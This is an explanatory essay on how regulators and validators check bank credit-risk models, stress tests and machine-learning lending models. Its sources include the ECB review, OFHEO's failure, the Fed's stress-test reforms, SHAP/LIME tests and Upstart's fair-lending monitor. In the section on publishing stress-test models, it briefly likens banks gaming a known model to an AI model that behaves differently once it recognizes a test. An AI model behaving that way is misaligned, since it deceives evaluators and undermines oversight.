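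Comparing banks' estimates fails when banks make the same mistake. Suppose ten banks give a group of companies default probabilities between 0.05% and 0.07%, and an eleventh gives them 0.5%. If 0.5% of the companies then default, the outlier was the only bank that was right, and a supervisor who had asked it to move closer to the others would have made the estimates more consistent but less accurate. Shared errors are likely because banks fit their models to the same good years, buy models from the same vendors and can all hold less capital if their estimates are lower.

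A source with different data and incentives is a better benchmark. When Behn and colleagues compared the safest group of German loans with a rating agency's default records, the PDs banks reported matched a grade of Aa3, close to the top of the scale, but the actual default rate matched Ba1, seven steps lower. They also found that banks underreported PDs less for companies with a public credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could easily check those PDs against the rating, but only 0.1% of the companies in their sample had one.

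### The European Central Bank's review

Supervisors can also check how banks built their models. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, began such a review in 2016. Together with national supervisors, it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 deficiencies that banks had to correct and rates about 30% of them as severe. The resulting measures raised risk-weighted assets for the reviewed models by 12%, or about €275 billion, and lowered the banks' main capital ratio by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

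The ECB found the most widespread problems where defaults were rare. For loans to larger companies and banks and for specialized lending, 96% of the investigations produced at least one severe finding about the PD or the estimated loss after default. These banks had so few defaults of their own that they relied on outside data, and some had trouble finding data on borrowers similar to theirs. For loans to households and small businesses, 67% of investigations produced a severe finding about the PD. Even so, the ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, often with restrictions.

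The review reflects poorly on the banks' own validators, who should already have examined these models because they were in regular use. When the ECB looked at how banks managed their models in general, how validation was organized and carried out was among the most common sources of findings. Validation and governance also produced the most findings for models of losses from the failure of a trading partner. The ECB told banks to strengthen independent validation and make sure someone followed up on the problems validators found.

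A count of findings does not show whether validators missed the deficiencies or reported them but lacked the influence to get them fixed, as at JPMorgan. A bank needs more skilled validators in the first case and managers who act on validators' reports in the second.

A bank can receive a finding for documenting its method poorly even if its estimated default probabilities turn out to be right. The ECB acknowledged that some findings arose because national authorities had interpreted the requirements differently or because earlier guidance was unclear. Others involved departures from rules that were still in draft.

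The €275 billion also needs careful interpretation, because it combines the effects of restrictions that supervisors imposed and model changes that they approved. Some restrictions were precautions against estimates based on too little data. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) presented the figure as the amount by which banks had underreported their risky assets, and the ECB (2021) said in its press release that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated". The German study is better evidence of prediction error because it compared PDs with defaults, although it covers one country and an earlier period.

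### The case for banks' own models

Regulators had good reasons to let banks use their own estimates. Under a flat risk weight, a bank needs the same capital for a loan to a secure manufacturer as for one to a struggling retailer. The retailer pays more interest, so the bank has an incentive to choose the riskier loan. Arnal and Lannoo support strict limits on internal models, but they accept that such models can measure risk more precisely and that the approval process encourages banks to build better risk systems.

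Risk weights also differ because banks' portfolios carry different risks. A later Basel Committee study found that average risk weights for mortgage portfolios ranged from 5% to 80%. Part of that range is legitimate, since a bank that lends 40% of a house's value takes less risk than one that lends 95%. A standardized weight that treats two very different portfolios alike can be as misleading as a biased model.

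The German evidence supports part of this defense. The models in approved portfolios ranked borrowers better, and banks that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, mostly to companies with low PDs. The reform was meant to encourage lending to safer companies, but these were also the companies whose risk the banks understated most. Behn and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of the extra lending against the risks of holding less capital.

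The argument for internal models is therefore strongest for ranking borrowers by risk, while the evidence against them mostly concerns the level of the estimates. This suggests letting banks rank their own borrowers while someone else limits how far the estimates can lower capital requirements. Behn and colleagues doubted that regulators' own models would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too.

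Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, collected records of banks' revisions to their risk models and found that actual penalties gave banks only weak incentives to improve their models and failed to deter misreporting.

### A limit that does not depend on the model

In 2017 the Basel Committee adopted the *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its total risk-weighted assets. The bank must use whichever is higher, the total from its approved models or 72.5% of the total from the standardized weights. Arnal and Lannoo repeat the committee's example of a bank with a total of 76 from its models and 140 from the standardized weights. The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5, so the bank's capital requirement, at 8% of risk-weighted assets, rises from 6.08 to 8.12.

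Applying this rule does not require understanding the models or deciding whether a low PD reflects a safe borrower or a biased estimate. Unlike benchmarking across banks, the floor also limits the effect of errors that all banks share, because the standardized weights generally do not come from the banks' estimates.

The floor is a crude limit, though. If the bank's models gave 110 instead of 76, the bank could lower its PD estimates until the total fell to 101.5 before the floor had any effect. Below that point, the bank saves no capital by lowering its PDs further, but it also saves none by replacing a risky loan with a safer one that has the same standardized weight. The floor also penalizes a bank whose borrowers really are unusually safe.

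The EU is phasing in the floor, which stands at 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may use a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for some companies without a credit rating, but only those whose PD it estimates at 0.5% or less. The floor for these loans therefore depends partly on the bank's own PD estimates, whose effect it is supposed to limit. In *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, Walker (2025) estimated that the complete rule would raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 8% on average by 2033.

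On March 19, 2026, US regulators instead proposed to stop the largest banks from using internal models for credit-risk capital, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Their proposal has no general output floor, which Risk.net's *US blows the floors off Basel III* described as abandoning a limit that the same regulators had fought for. For loans, however, a floor would have little effect once banks' models no longer set the requirement.

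The US proposal has added to pressure for change in Europe. In July 2026 the European Commission announced that it would review the floor and the treatment of companies without ratings (Regulation Tomorrow, *European Commission communication on competitiveness in single banking market*, 2026). According to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026), making the temporary concessions permanent would reduce capital requirements by 2033 more than any other option under discussion. The French supervisor wants permanent changes, but its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting, Wilkes reported in October (*French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, 2026). MLex expects legislative proposals in early 2027 (*EU Banking competitiveness report and proposals*).

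A senior official at the French supervisor argues that the ECB's review and later repairs to credit models have already dealt with the variation between banks (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Earlier that year, Arnal and Lannoo wrote that substantial variation remained after the review. If the official is right, one of the main arguments for the output floor is weaker than it was in 2017. But smaller differences between banks would not show that their PDs are high enough, because the banks could all be underestimating the same risks.

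## Stress tests run by regulators: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Reserve

A supervisor who distrusts banks' own estimates can build a separate model and use it to set capital requirements. Unlike a bank, the supervisor saves no money by understating risk. But someone then has to check the supervisor's model, and the banks have a strong interest in learning how it works. Two US regulators have set capital requirements this way. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published every equation in its model and never updated them. The Federal Reserve long disclosed its models only in part, and in September 2026 it adopted rules that open them to public comment.

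In a stress test, the regulator imagines a severe recession and uses models to project each bank's losses in it. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve assumed that unemployment would peak at 10%, house prices would fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). If a bank had $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, and the models projected a net loss of $3 billion, its capital ratio would fall from 12% to 9%. The Federal Reserve would require a *stress capital buffer* of 3%, plus an allowance for dividends, on top of the ordinary minimum.

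Such a projection is hard to backtest because the recession it assumes usually doesn't happen. A reviewer can still test the equations by waiting a few years, replacing the scenario's house prices and interest rates with the actual ones, and comparing the predicted defaults with the real ones.

### A perfect record until the rescue

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee home loans, and by mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate the two companies and required it to check every quarter whether each had enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the test, which came into force in the third quarter of 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, prominent economists put the risk of insolvency for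 a company that met the standard at "effectively zero".

According to *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters through June 2008. Even at the end of March 2008, when house prices were already falling, the test showed a substantial capital surplus at both companies. On September 6, 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control of them. The rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

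### Rebuilding the test

OFHEO's equations predicted whether a borrower would default or repay early. The inputs included the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO had fitted the equations to loans made between 1979 and 1997. Frame and colleagues applied them to a large commercial database of the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. Frame and colleagues used actual house prices and interest rates, so any error came from the equations, not the scenario.

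The equations consistently predicted too few defaults. Between 2002 and 2006 the errors were small enough that a validator could easily have let them pass, but they then grew quickly. At the end of 2007, the equations predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5%, and the actual rate was about 2.0%. In 2008 the prediction was still about 0.5%, but the actual rate was 2.5%.

Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using the latest seven years of data. This alone cut the errors after 2006 by about half. In data from before 2000, borrowers with a down payment of less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down at least 40%. By the end of 2008, the updated estimate had risen to 16 times. A third version added credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county-level house prices. It predicted the rise in defaults,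 though from 2008 it predicted too many. Most of this improvement came from the unemployment and house-price data.

Frame and colleagues ran the ten-year stress test with each version to see what difference this would have made to capital. The law already required capital equal to 0.45% of guaranteed loans, so the test would have raised the requirement only when projected losses exceeded that figure.

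| Default equations | When losses exceed 0.45%, with OFHEO's scenario | When losses exceed 0.45%, with the actual fall in house prices | Projected loss in Q3 2008, with OFHEO's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 | 0.5% |
| Updated every quarter | Q4 2007 | Early 2007 | 1.7% |
| Updated, with added data | Q2 2007 | Q3 2006 | 3.7% |

With the original test, the warning would have come in the quarter of the rescue. Better equations would have moved it five quarters earlier, a harsher scenario three, and both together two years.

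The ten-year default forecasts also separate the effect of the outdated equations from that of OFHEO's milder scenario. Under OFHEO's scenario, the re-estimated equations predicted default rates 1 to 3 percentage points higher than the originals did through 2006, and about 6 points higher by the end of 2008. Switching to the harsher scenario added about 2 points throughout. The two effects were therefore similar in size during the housing boom, but by the end of 2008 the effect of the outdated equations was about three times as large.

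In OFHEO's scenario, house prices fell by 11% from their peak, while the actual fall was 18%. Frame and colleagues do not treat this as a flaw in itself, since requiring enough capital for any conceivable slump might impose costs greater than the benefit. But they criticize the assumption that prices would rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, because new loans are most likely to default in their early years.

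Even the best version of the test gave poor early warning. It implied that in 2006 the companies could have survived the coming housing bust with hardly any capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. The test counted only loans already on the books, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. In 2002 the government's auditors had advised OFHEO not to project future lending because the assumptions would be speculative. They would have been, but by leaving out future loans, OFHEO in effect assumed that those loans would cause no losses.

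### Why OFHEO never updated the equations

The 1992 law required OFHEO to seek public comment on the test and to describe it precisely enough for anyone to run it. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, partly so that the companies could predict their own requirements. Any substantial change then required another round of public comment, review by other agencies and republication. Frame and colleagues argue that this discouraged OFHEO from improving the model and turned the test into a compliance exercise.

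Publication may not have been the main obstacle, though. OFHEO issued technical amendments in 2006, so it could change the rule. But OFHEO was also politically weak. Congress had to approve its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial 2005 budget was conditional on replacing its director. OFHEO might have hesitated to raise the companies' requirements even with a secret model. In the terms bank supervisors use for effective challenge, it had formal independence but very little influence. One case cannot show how much of the delay came from publication and how much from political weakness.

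### Who checks the Federal Reserve's models

The Federal Reserve began annual stress tests of the largest banks after the 2008 crisis. According to its *Stress Testing Policy Statement*, the Federal Reserve holds its own models to the standards it sets for banks. A Model Validation Unit of Federal Reserve staff reviews these models.

The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General compared this work with the 2011 guidance, and its report, *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement* (2015), describes problems that would have been familiar at many banks. The unit relied partly on supplemental reviewers, who received no formal feedback on their validation work. For some specialized models, it had so few qualified people that losing one could have been a serious problem. When developers changed a model late in the annual cycle, the reviewers could not validate the change before the test. The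 list of models lacked several items that the guidance called for. When something had limited a review, the reviewers did not tell management in the validation report.

The unit had itself concluded in 2014 that its staffing fell short of industry practice, and it planned to use dedicated reviewers. The inspector general pointed out that a reviewer who checks the same model every year may stop looking at it afresh. Management generally agreed with the eight recommendations. The inspector general examined procedures and did not test predictions, so these findings do not show that the projected losses were wrong. But the late changes left a gap in validation, because a bank's capital requirement could depend on a version of the model that no validator had examined.

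A year later, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found weaknesses in how the Federal Reserve managed model risk. It also faulted the Fed for not analyzing whether its one severe scenario covered a wide enough range of possible crises, according to A&O Shearman's *US Government Accountability Office Reports on Limitations in Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2016).

Simple benchmark models can make up for some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a detailed model projects that a bank would lose 12% of its $50 billion of credit-card loans in a severe recession, or $6 billion. If similar lenders lost 18% in the worst recession on record, a benchmark that applies that rate gives $9 billion. The bank's customers may be safer than those of similar lenders, but the model's developers should have to show that they are. The Federal Reserve also calls for simpler and more transparent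 methods in the official models where appropriate.

The re-estimated equations for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show that a benchmark could have helped OFHEO. From 2000 onward, they gave higher ten-year default forecasts than OFHEO's equations under the same scenario. OFHEO could have seen that gap at the time, without knowing what house prices would do.

### What publication gains and loses

Publishing a model's equations lets outsiders look for mistakes, and Frame and colleagues could rebuild OFHEO's test only because its equations were public. But they did so years after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had failed, and no one had made OFHEO act on such a comparison earlier.

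Banks have an immediate reason to check the Federal Reserve's loss projections, because correcting an overestimate can reduce the capital they need. In September 2025, after Morgan Stanley asked for a reduction, the Fed decided that its projected losses on one group of the bank's loans were too high. It lowered the bank's capital buffer from 5.1% to 4.3%, according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*. The change reduced the capital the bank needs by $800 million for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

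But a bank gains nothing by reporting an error in its favor. Suppose a model contains ten errors, each worth 0.2 percentage points of capital. Five make the capital requirement too high and five make it too low, so they cancel out. If banks report the first five and the regulator corrects only those, the requirement ends up one percentage point too low, even though every correction was justified. Academics and public-interest groups could look for the other five, but they have less money at stake and usually less data.

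A bank that knows the equations can also choose its loans to suit them, a little like an AI model that behaves differently once it recognizes a test. If a published model projects a 6% loss on every office loan, the bank has the same incentive to choose riskier loans as it has under a flat risk weight. It could replace $20 billion of office loans with loans in weaker cities that would actually lose 10%. The projected loss would stay at $1.2 billion while the actual loss rose to $2 billion. Frame and colleagues warn that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have taken risks the published model missed, but they do not show that the companies chose loans for that reason.

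Keeping the model secret makes it harder for banks to tailor their holdings to it, though they can still infer something about it from their results each year. But secrecy also means that fewer people can find the regulator's mistakes, and a bank may not understand why its capital requirement has changed. A regulator could also publish the model that sets the requirement and keep a second one private. If the two models' projections diverged after publication, the regulator would have reason to examine what the banks had been buying.

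### The 2025 proposal

In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the tests, and banking groups sued it over the lack of public comment. The following October, it published its models for comment and issued a proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), to seek comment on future material model changes and on each year's scenarios.

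Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued that the program had too little openness, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The groups that had sued said flaws in the secret models had made requirements volatile and credit more expensive, according to Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*.

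Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cast the only vote against the proposal. He predicted "overly optimistic projections", partly because banks would game the test and partly because the Federal Reserve would make less conservative modeling choices. A month earlier, in the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he had suggested separating the test from binding capital requirements. According to Orrick's summary, supervisors could then keep changing the models and scenarios. Banks would gain less by gaming such a test, but it would also have less influence, and at Silicon Valley Bank supervisors had seen the problem without forcing a change in time.

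In February 2026, the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that public comment was already making the tests stagnate, since the frozen buffers no longer matched the banks' current risks. The Federal Reserve still ran the 2026 test, which projected more than $708 billion in losses and a 1.6 percentage point fall in the banks' combined capital ratio, but the results did not change their buffers.

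### The rules adopted in September 2026

The Federal Reserve voted six to one at the end of September 2026 to adopt the final rules, with Barr again opposed. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will seek comment every year on the scenarios and on material model changes, and will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, which also describes the final rules as largely the same as the proposal.

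The Federal Reserve expects two-year averaging to shrink yearly changes in requirements by about half, with no material effect on the overall level of requirements. Simple arithmetic suggests the same reduction if a bank's results vary independently from year to year. The two-year average changes by half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, and that difference is typically as large as the change from one year to the next. Averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, its buffer reflects only 4% in the first year.

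Banking groups welcomed the rules. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, argued that the stress tests were increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements and instead use them to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

The Federal Reserve has more freedom than OFHEO had because it does not depend on Congress for its budget. It also plans to revise its scenarios every year. Whether its equations go out of date will depend partly on which changes it treats as material, because only those have to wait for public comment. Defining "material" broadly would slow the kind of routine re-estimation that OFHEO neglected, but defining it narrowly would let the Federal Reserve make important changes without giving outsiders a chance to check them.

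## Machine-learning credit models: explanations, rival models and an outside monitor

Outsiders could rebuild the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because its equations were public and each coefficient had a plain meaning. But a validator who has all the code for a machine-learning credit model may still be unable to tell why it rejected an applicant. Reviewing the theory behind such a model achieves little, so validators instead run explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. They also build a simpler rival model to see where its decisions differ from the complex model's and whether those differences improve results.

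### Why these models are hard to read

A traditional scorecard assigns points to each fact about an applicant and adds them up. It might subtract 30 points for a missed payment, whatever else is in the file, and a validator can ask whether 30 is reasonable. Most scorecards come from logistic regression, in which each input shifts the log-odds of default by an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs.

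A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed a payment and, if so, whether they use more than 80% of their credit limit. The software fits the first tree to the default records, the second to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. Since each tree combines several questions, the effect of a missed payment depends on the rest of the applicant's file. A single tree is easy to read, but each prediction is the sum of hundreds of them, and the developer did not choose which questions they combine. A neural network also mixes its inputs, by passing weighted sums of them through layers of simple nonlinear functions.

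### How much accuracy they add

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to compare such models on real credit-bureau records. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) uses records of people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. It tests the models on about 230,000 borrowers, 15% of whom defaulted on a card within two years.

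| Model | Number of inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |

AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The logistic regression misranked 18.0% of such pairs and the boosted trees 12.9%, over a quarter fewer.

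That is a large gain, but the boosted trees also had almost 15 times as many inputs. On the same 44 inputs, the small neural network did worse than the logistic regression. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the method from that of the extra data.

Six further models from technology companies provide a little more evidence on this. The companies limited the complexity of three of them: one used only 20 inputs, one combined several linear models, and one used boosted trees in which most inputs could only raise or only lower the predicted risk. Blattner and colleagues concealed which model got which score, but only one of the six scored below 0.863, so at least two of the three simpler designs came within 0.008 of the best boosted trees. Much of the gain evidently did not require unrestricted complexity, though the simpler models were not necessarily easy to read, since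 a linear model with hundreds of inputs is still a lot to check.

### Shapley values

The most common explanation tools use Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between an applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference applicant.

Suppose the reference applicant uses little of their credit limit, has never missed a payment and has a predicted default risk of 5%. A rejected applicant uses nearly all of the limit, has missed a payment and has a predicted risk of 25%. Changing only the reference applicant's credit use raises the risk to 9%, and changing only the payment record raises it to 11%. The contribution of each input depends on which one changes first, so the method averages over both orders:

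| Order of changes | Credit use adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use first | 9 − 5 = 4 points | 25 − 9 = 16 points |
| Missed payment first | 25 − 11 = 14 points | 11 − 5 = 6 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 points | 11 points |

The two values add up to the 20-point gap. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Ten inputs have 3.6 million orders, so software such as the SHAP package approximates the values for large models.

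A validator would want to know that half of the 20-point gap arises only when the two changes occur together, but the averages don't show this. Separately, the changes add 4 and 6 points. A plain scorecard that added 9 points for high credit use and 11 for a missed payment would give this applicant the same Shapley values, but it would treat other applicants quite differently. The values also don't predict what would happen if the applicant's record improved. Without the missed payment, the predicted risk would fall to 9%, a drop of 16 points rather than the 11 given by its Shapley value.

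LIME, the main alternative, makes small changes to an applicant's details, records how the credit model's predictions shift and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its explanations can be wrong where the credit model is far from linear.

### Testing the explanation tools

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the regulations discourage giving more than four. A wrong explanation can therefore mislead an applicant as well as a validator. Blattner and colleagues asked technology companies to name the four main drivers of rejection for each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk was above 10%. Five companies did so, and the researchers added four open-source versions.

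Nobody knew the true drivers, because the models and data were real and came with no answer key. The researchers instead checked each answer in two indirect ways. They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four inputs and asked whether the model would reject that person too. If the four inputs really account for the rejection, it usually should. They also improved the four inputs and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. For the complex models, the average results were:

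| How the tool chose four inputs | Similar applicants the model would accept | Rejected applicants who would pass after the four inputs improved |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The better SHAP tools clearly identified inputs that mattered, while LIME did barely better than choosing inputs at random. Two tools that used SHAP did much worse than the other four, apparently because they ranked inputs by the absolute size of their effect. For example, if a long credit history lowers an applicant's risk by 8 points and a missed payment raises it by 6, they would rank the long history first, even though it cannot be a reason for rejection.

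On the logistic regression, LIME did far better. Improving the inputs it identified lowered the predicted risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for the better SHAP tools. This makes sense because LIME relies on a linear approximation. A validator therefore needs to test an explanation tool on the model it is meant to explain.

The better SHAP tools did well on the first check but changed few decisions on the second. Blattner and colleagues attribute this to correlation between inputs. An applicant who resembles a rejected applicant on four inputs usually resembles them on many related inputs too, but the second check changed only those four. In a model with 652 inputs, four rarely decide the outcome alone.

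The tools also disagreed with one another. When two of the better SHAP tools each named four inputs for the complex models, they had 1.8 in common on average, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Some of the disagreement is superficial, as when one tool names mortgage payments 30 days late and another names payments 60 days late. The inputs on which the SHAP tools differed were often closely correlated. But grouping inputs by the kind of information they held raised agreement only to 2.25 out of four. Grouping them into four broad loan categories raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories the tools would often agree by chance.

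Another of the study's findings may be more useful to validators. When the researchers applied the models to data from a different period, some tools identified inputs that accounted for much of the change in predictions. If a model's approvals drift, a validator could use such a tool to decide where to look first.

### Simpler challenger models

An accurate explanation shows a validator what the model relied on, but the model may have been wrong to rely on it. Comparing the model with a simpler challenger model adds evidence about which borrowers repaid.

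Suppose a bank tests a complex model and a scorecard on 10,000 past borrowers whose records it did not use to build either one. Each model accepts the 7,000 borrowers it rates safest. Both accept the same 6,400 and reject the same 2,400, so they differ only on the remaining 1,200. Of the 600 borrowers whom only the complex model accepts, 30 defaulted, compared with 54 of the 600 whom only the scorecard accepts.

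If defaults are independent, that difference is about 2.7 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. A recession would probably have raised defaults in both groups, so this comparison depends less on the state of the economy than a test of one model against its own forecast does. If a repaid loan earns $800 and a default loses $6,000, avoiding 24 defaults is worth 24 × $6,800, or about $163,000. The bank can weigh that against the cost of running, validating and explaining the complex model.

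The validator can then examine the 1,200 borrowers. Perhaps the complex model accepts people who use most of their credit limit but whose balances have been falling for a year. The developers could add that combination to the scorecard and repeat the comparison. If most of the complex model's advantage disappears, the bank can get nearly the same accuracy from a scorecard its staff can read. Or perhaps many of the 1,200 have missing balances that the software recorded as zero, in which case the advantage might vanish when a credit bureau changes its reporting. Like other tests on past borrowers, the comparison leaves out applicants the bank had already turned away.

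Bank validators also build machine-learning challengers to test existing models, as Risk.net's *Banks tout machine learning amid regulatory concerns* describes. If a complex challenger performs no better than a simple model, that is good evidence that the simple model has captured most of the information in the data.

### Upstart opens its model to an outside monitor

Upstart is an online platform whose machine-learning model evaluates personal loans for banks and other lenders. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that the model's use of education data could make loans more expensive for graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an outside monitor. Under the agreement,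 the firm would consult the parties and then choose the tests it reasonably believed appropriate (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund announced two years of monitoring, but the work lasted until March 2024. The monitor, Relman Colfax, brought in a machine-learning firm and a statistician with experience in discrimination cases. Upstart supplied borrower data, information about its modeling methods and a copy of its pricing software. Precautions to protect Upstart's trade secrets made the tests much slower than a company's own would be. Lenders generally don't record the race of people who apply for personal loans, so the monitor relied on Upstart's own estimates, which Upstart derived from surnames and addresses.

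Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the second of four public reports with that title, describes how Upstart's system works. The model predicts how likely a borrower is to default or repay early. Pricing software turns these predictions into an interest rate, and an applicant gets no offer if the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, first looked for proxies, inputs that are useful to the model mainly because they stand in for race, sex or age. It found no input likely to be a proxy. But it could test only one input at a time, and a machine-learning model can combine harmless-looking inputs into something that tracks race. Because the model was hard to interpret, Relman Colfax could not rule this out, which left one of its main questions partly unanswered. It suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits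 of its model against those of a more interpretable one.

Approval rates were easier to test because the monitor needed only the model's decisions. It divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and investigated any ratio below 0.90. For example, if lenders approve 45% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.80. In the actual tests, only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. Under the legal test the monitor applied, it then had to ask whether another model could meet Upstart's business needs with a smaller gap, because a low ratio does not by itself show illegal discrimination.

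### The search for a less discriminatory model

Blattner and colleagues tried dropping the inputs that contributed most to the gap from their own models, but this barely improved fairness and made the predictions significantly worse. Automated searches through many possible models did better. Relman Colfax ran a search of this kind on Upstart's model, retraining it with many combinations of inputs and settings and measuring the error and the approval gaps each time.

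In the third report, Relman Colfax (2022) focused on two of the resulting models. Both narrowed the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The errors are in points on a scale that Upstart keeps confidential.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
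| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which puts any alternative at a disadvantage. Model 2 was also about as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default, so its extra error probably came mostly from predicting early repayment. Relman Colfax would likely have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax could therefore only recommend that Upstart use the same method on later versions.

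### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on when an alternative model is accurate enough. Both tested models by dividing past loans into several parts, or folds, and measuring the error on each fold after training on the others, but they used the results differently.

Suppose the existing model's errors on five folds are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and the alternative's are 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. Under the monitor's method, the monitor would accept the alternative because its average error is only 5 points higher, which is less than the standard error of the existing model's average, about 7 points. Upstart's method compares the two models fold by fold. The alternative is 5 points worse on every fold, so it is clearly less accurate, and Upstart would reject it.

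Upstart has the better argument about whether a difference exists. A fold full of unpredictable borrowers makes both models perform worse, and comparing them on the same folds removes that shared noise. The monitor mainly argued that a detectable difference may be too small to matter. That is also right, but the monitor's interval is a strange way to decide what matters. The monitor calculated that using 15 folds instead of five would shrink its allowance for Upstart's model from 10 points to about 5. A 7-point error would then fall outside the allowance instead of within it, even though its business cost would be the same.

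For more direct evidence, Relman Colfax trained two stand-in models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in testing may not last once a model is in use. However, Relman Colfax had chosen the less discriminatory model's inputs using data that included the 2019 loans, so those loans were not an independent test.

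A lender could avoid much of the dispute by deciding beforehand how much accuracy it would give up for a fairer model, as some already do. Relman Colfax argued that a lender that would keep using a model whose performance had slipped by 5% can hardly call the same loss unacceptable in a fairer model. Upstart replied that it differs from a bank because it depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to errors. That may justify a smaller allowance, but not necessarily zero. Upstart usually did not update its own model for an improvement of less than one point.

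In the final report, Relman Colfax (2024) warned that if lenders require a fairer model to be as accurate as the existing one, they will rarely adopt one, and testing for fairer models will become "window-dressing". Developers have already tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so nearly any alternative will score a little worse.

### What the monitor changed

Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations. It improved the discrimination tests it runs before each model update, accepted the 0.90 threshold as the trigger for a search, and put tighter limits on inputs that might stand in for age. Before the monitor began testing, Upstart had already made its biggest change to the education data by dropping schools' average admission-test scores.

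Upstart declined the recommendation that would most directly have changed which model it used. It said the monitor's approach would compromise accuracy and offered its own method for finding fairer models. The monitor did not validate that method. Upstart planned to use it to reduce approval gaps only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing the method's cost.

The monitor had the skill to challenge the model and more independence than an employee, although it relied on Upstart for data. Its influence was weaker because it could not delay an update while it finished a review or require Upstart to adopt the result. But it had the right to publish, which most bank validators lack. Relman Colfax knew of other companies that had used the reports to improve their own testing, so the monitor may have had some influence outside Upstart.

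### Accuracy against readability

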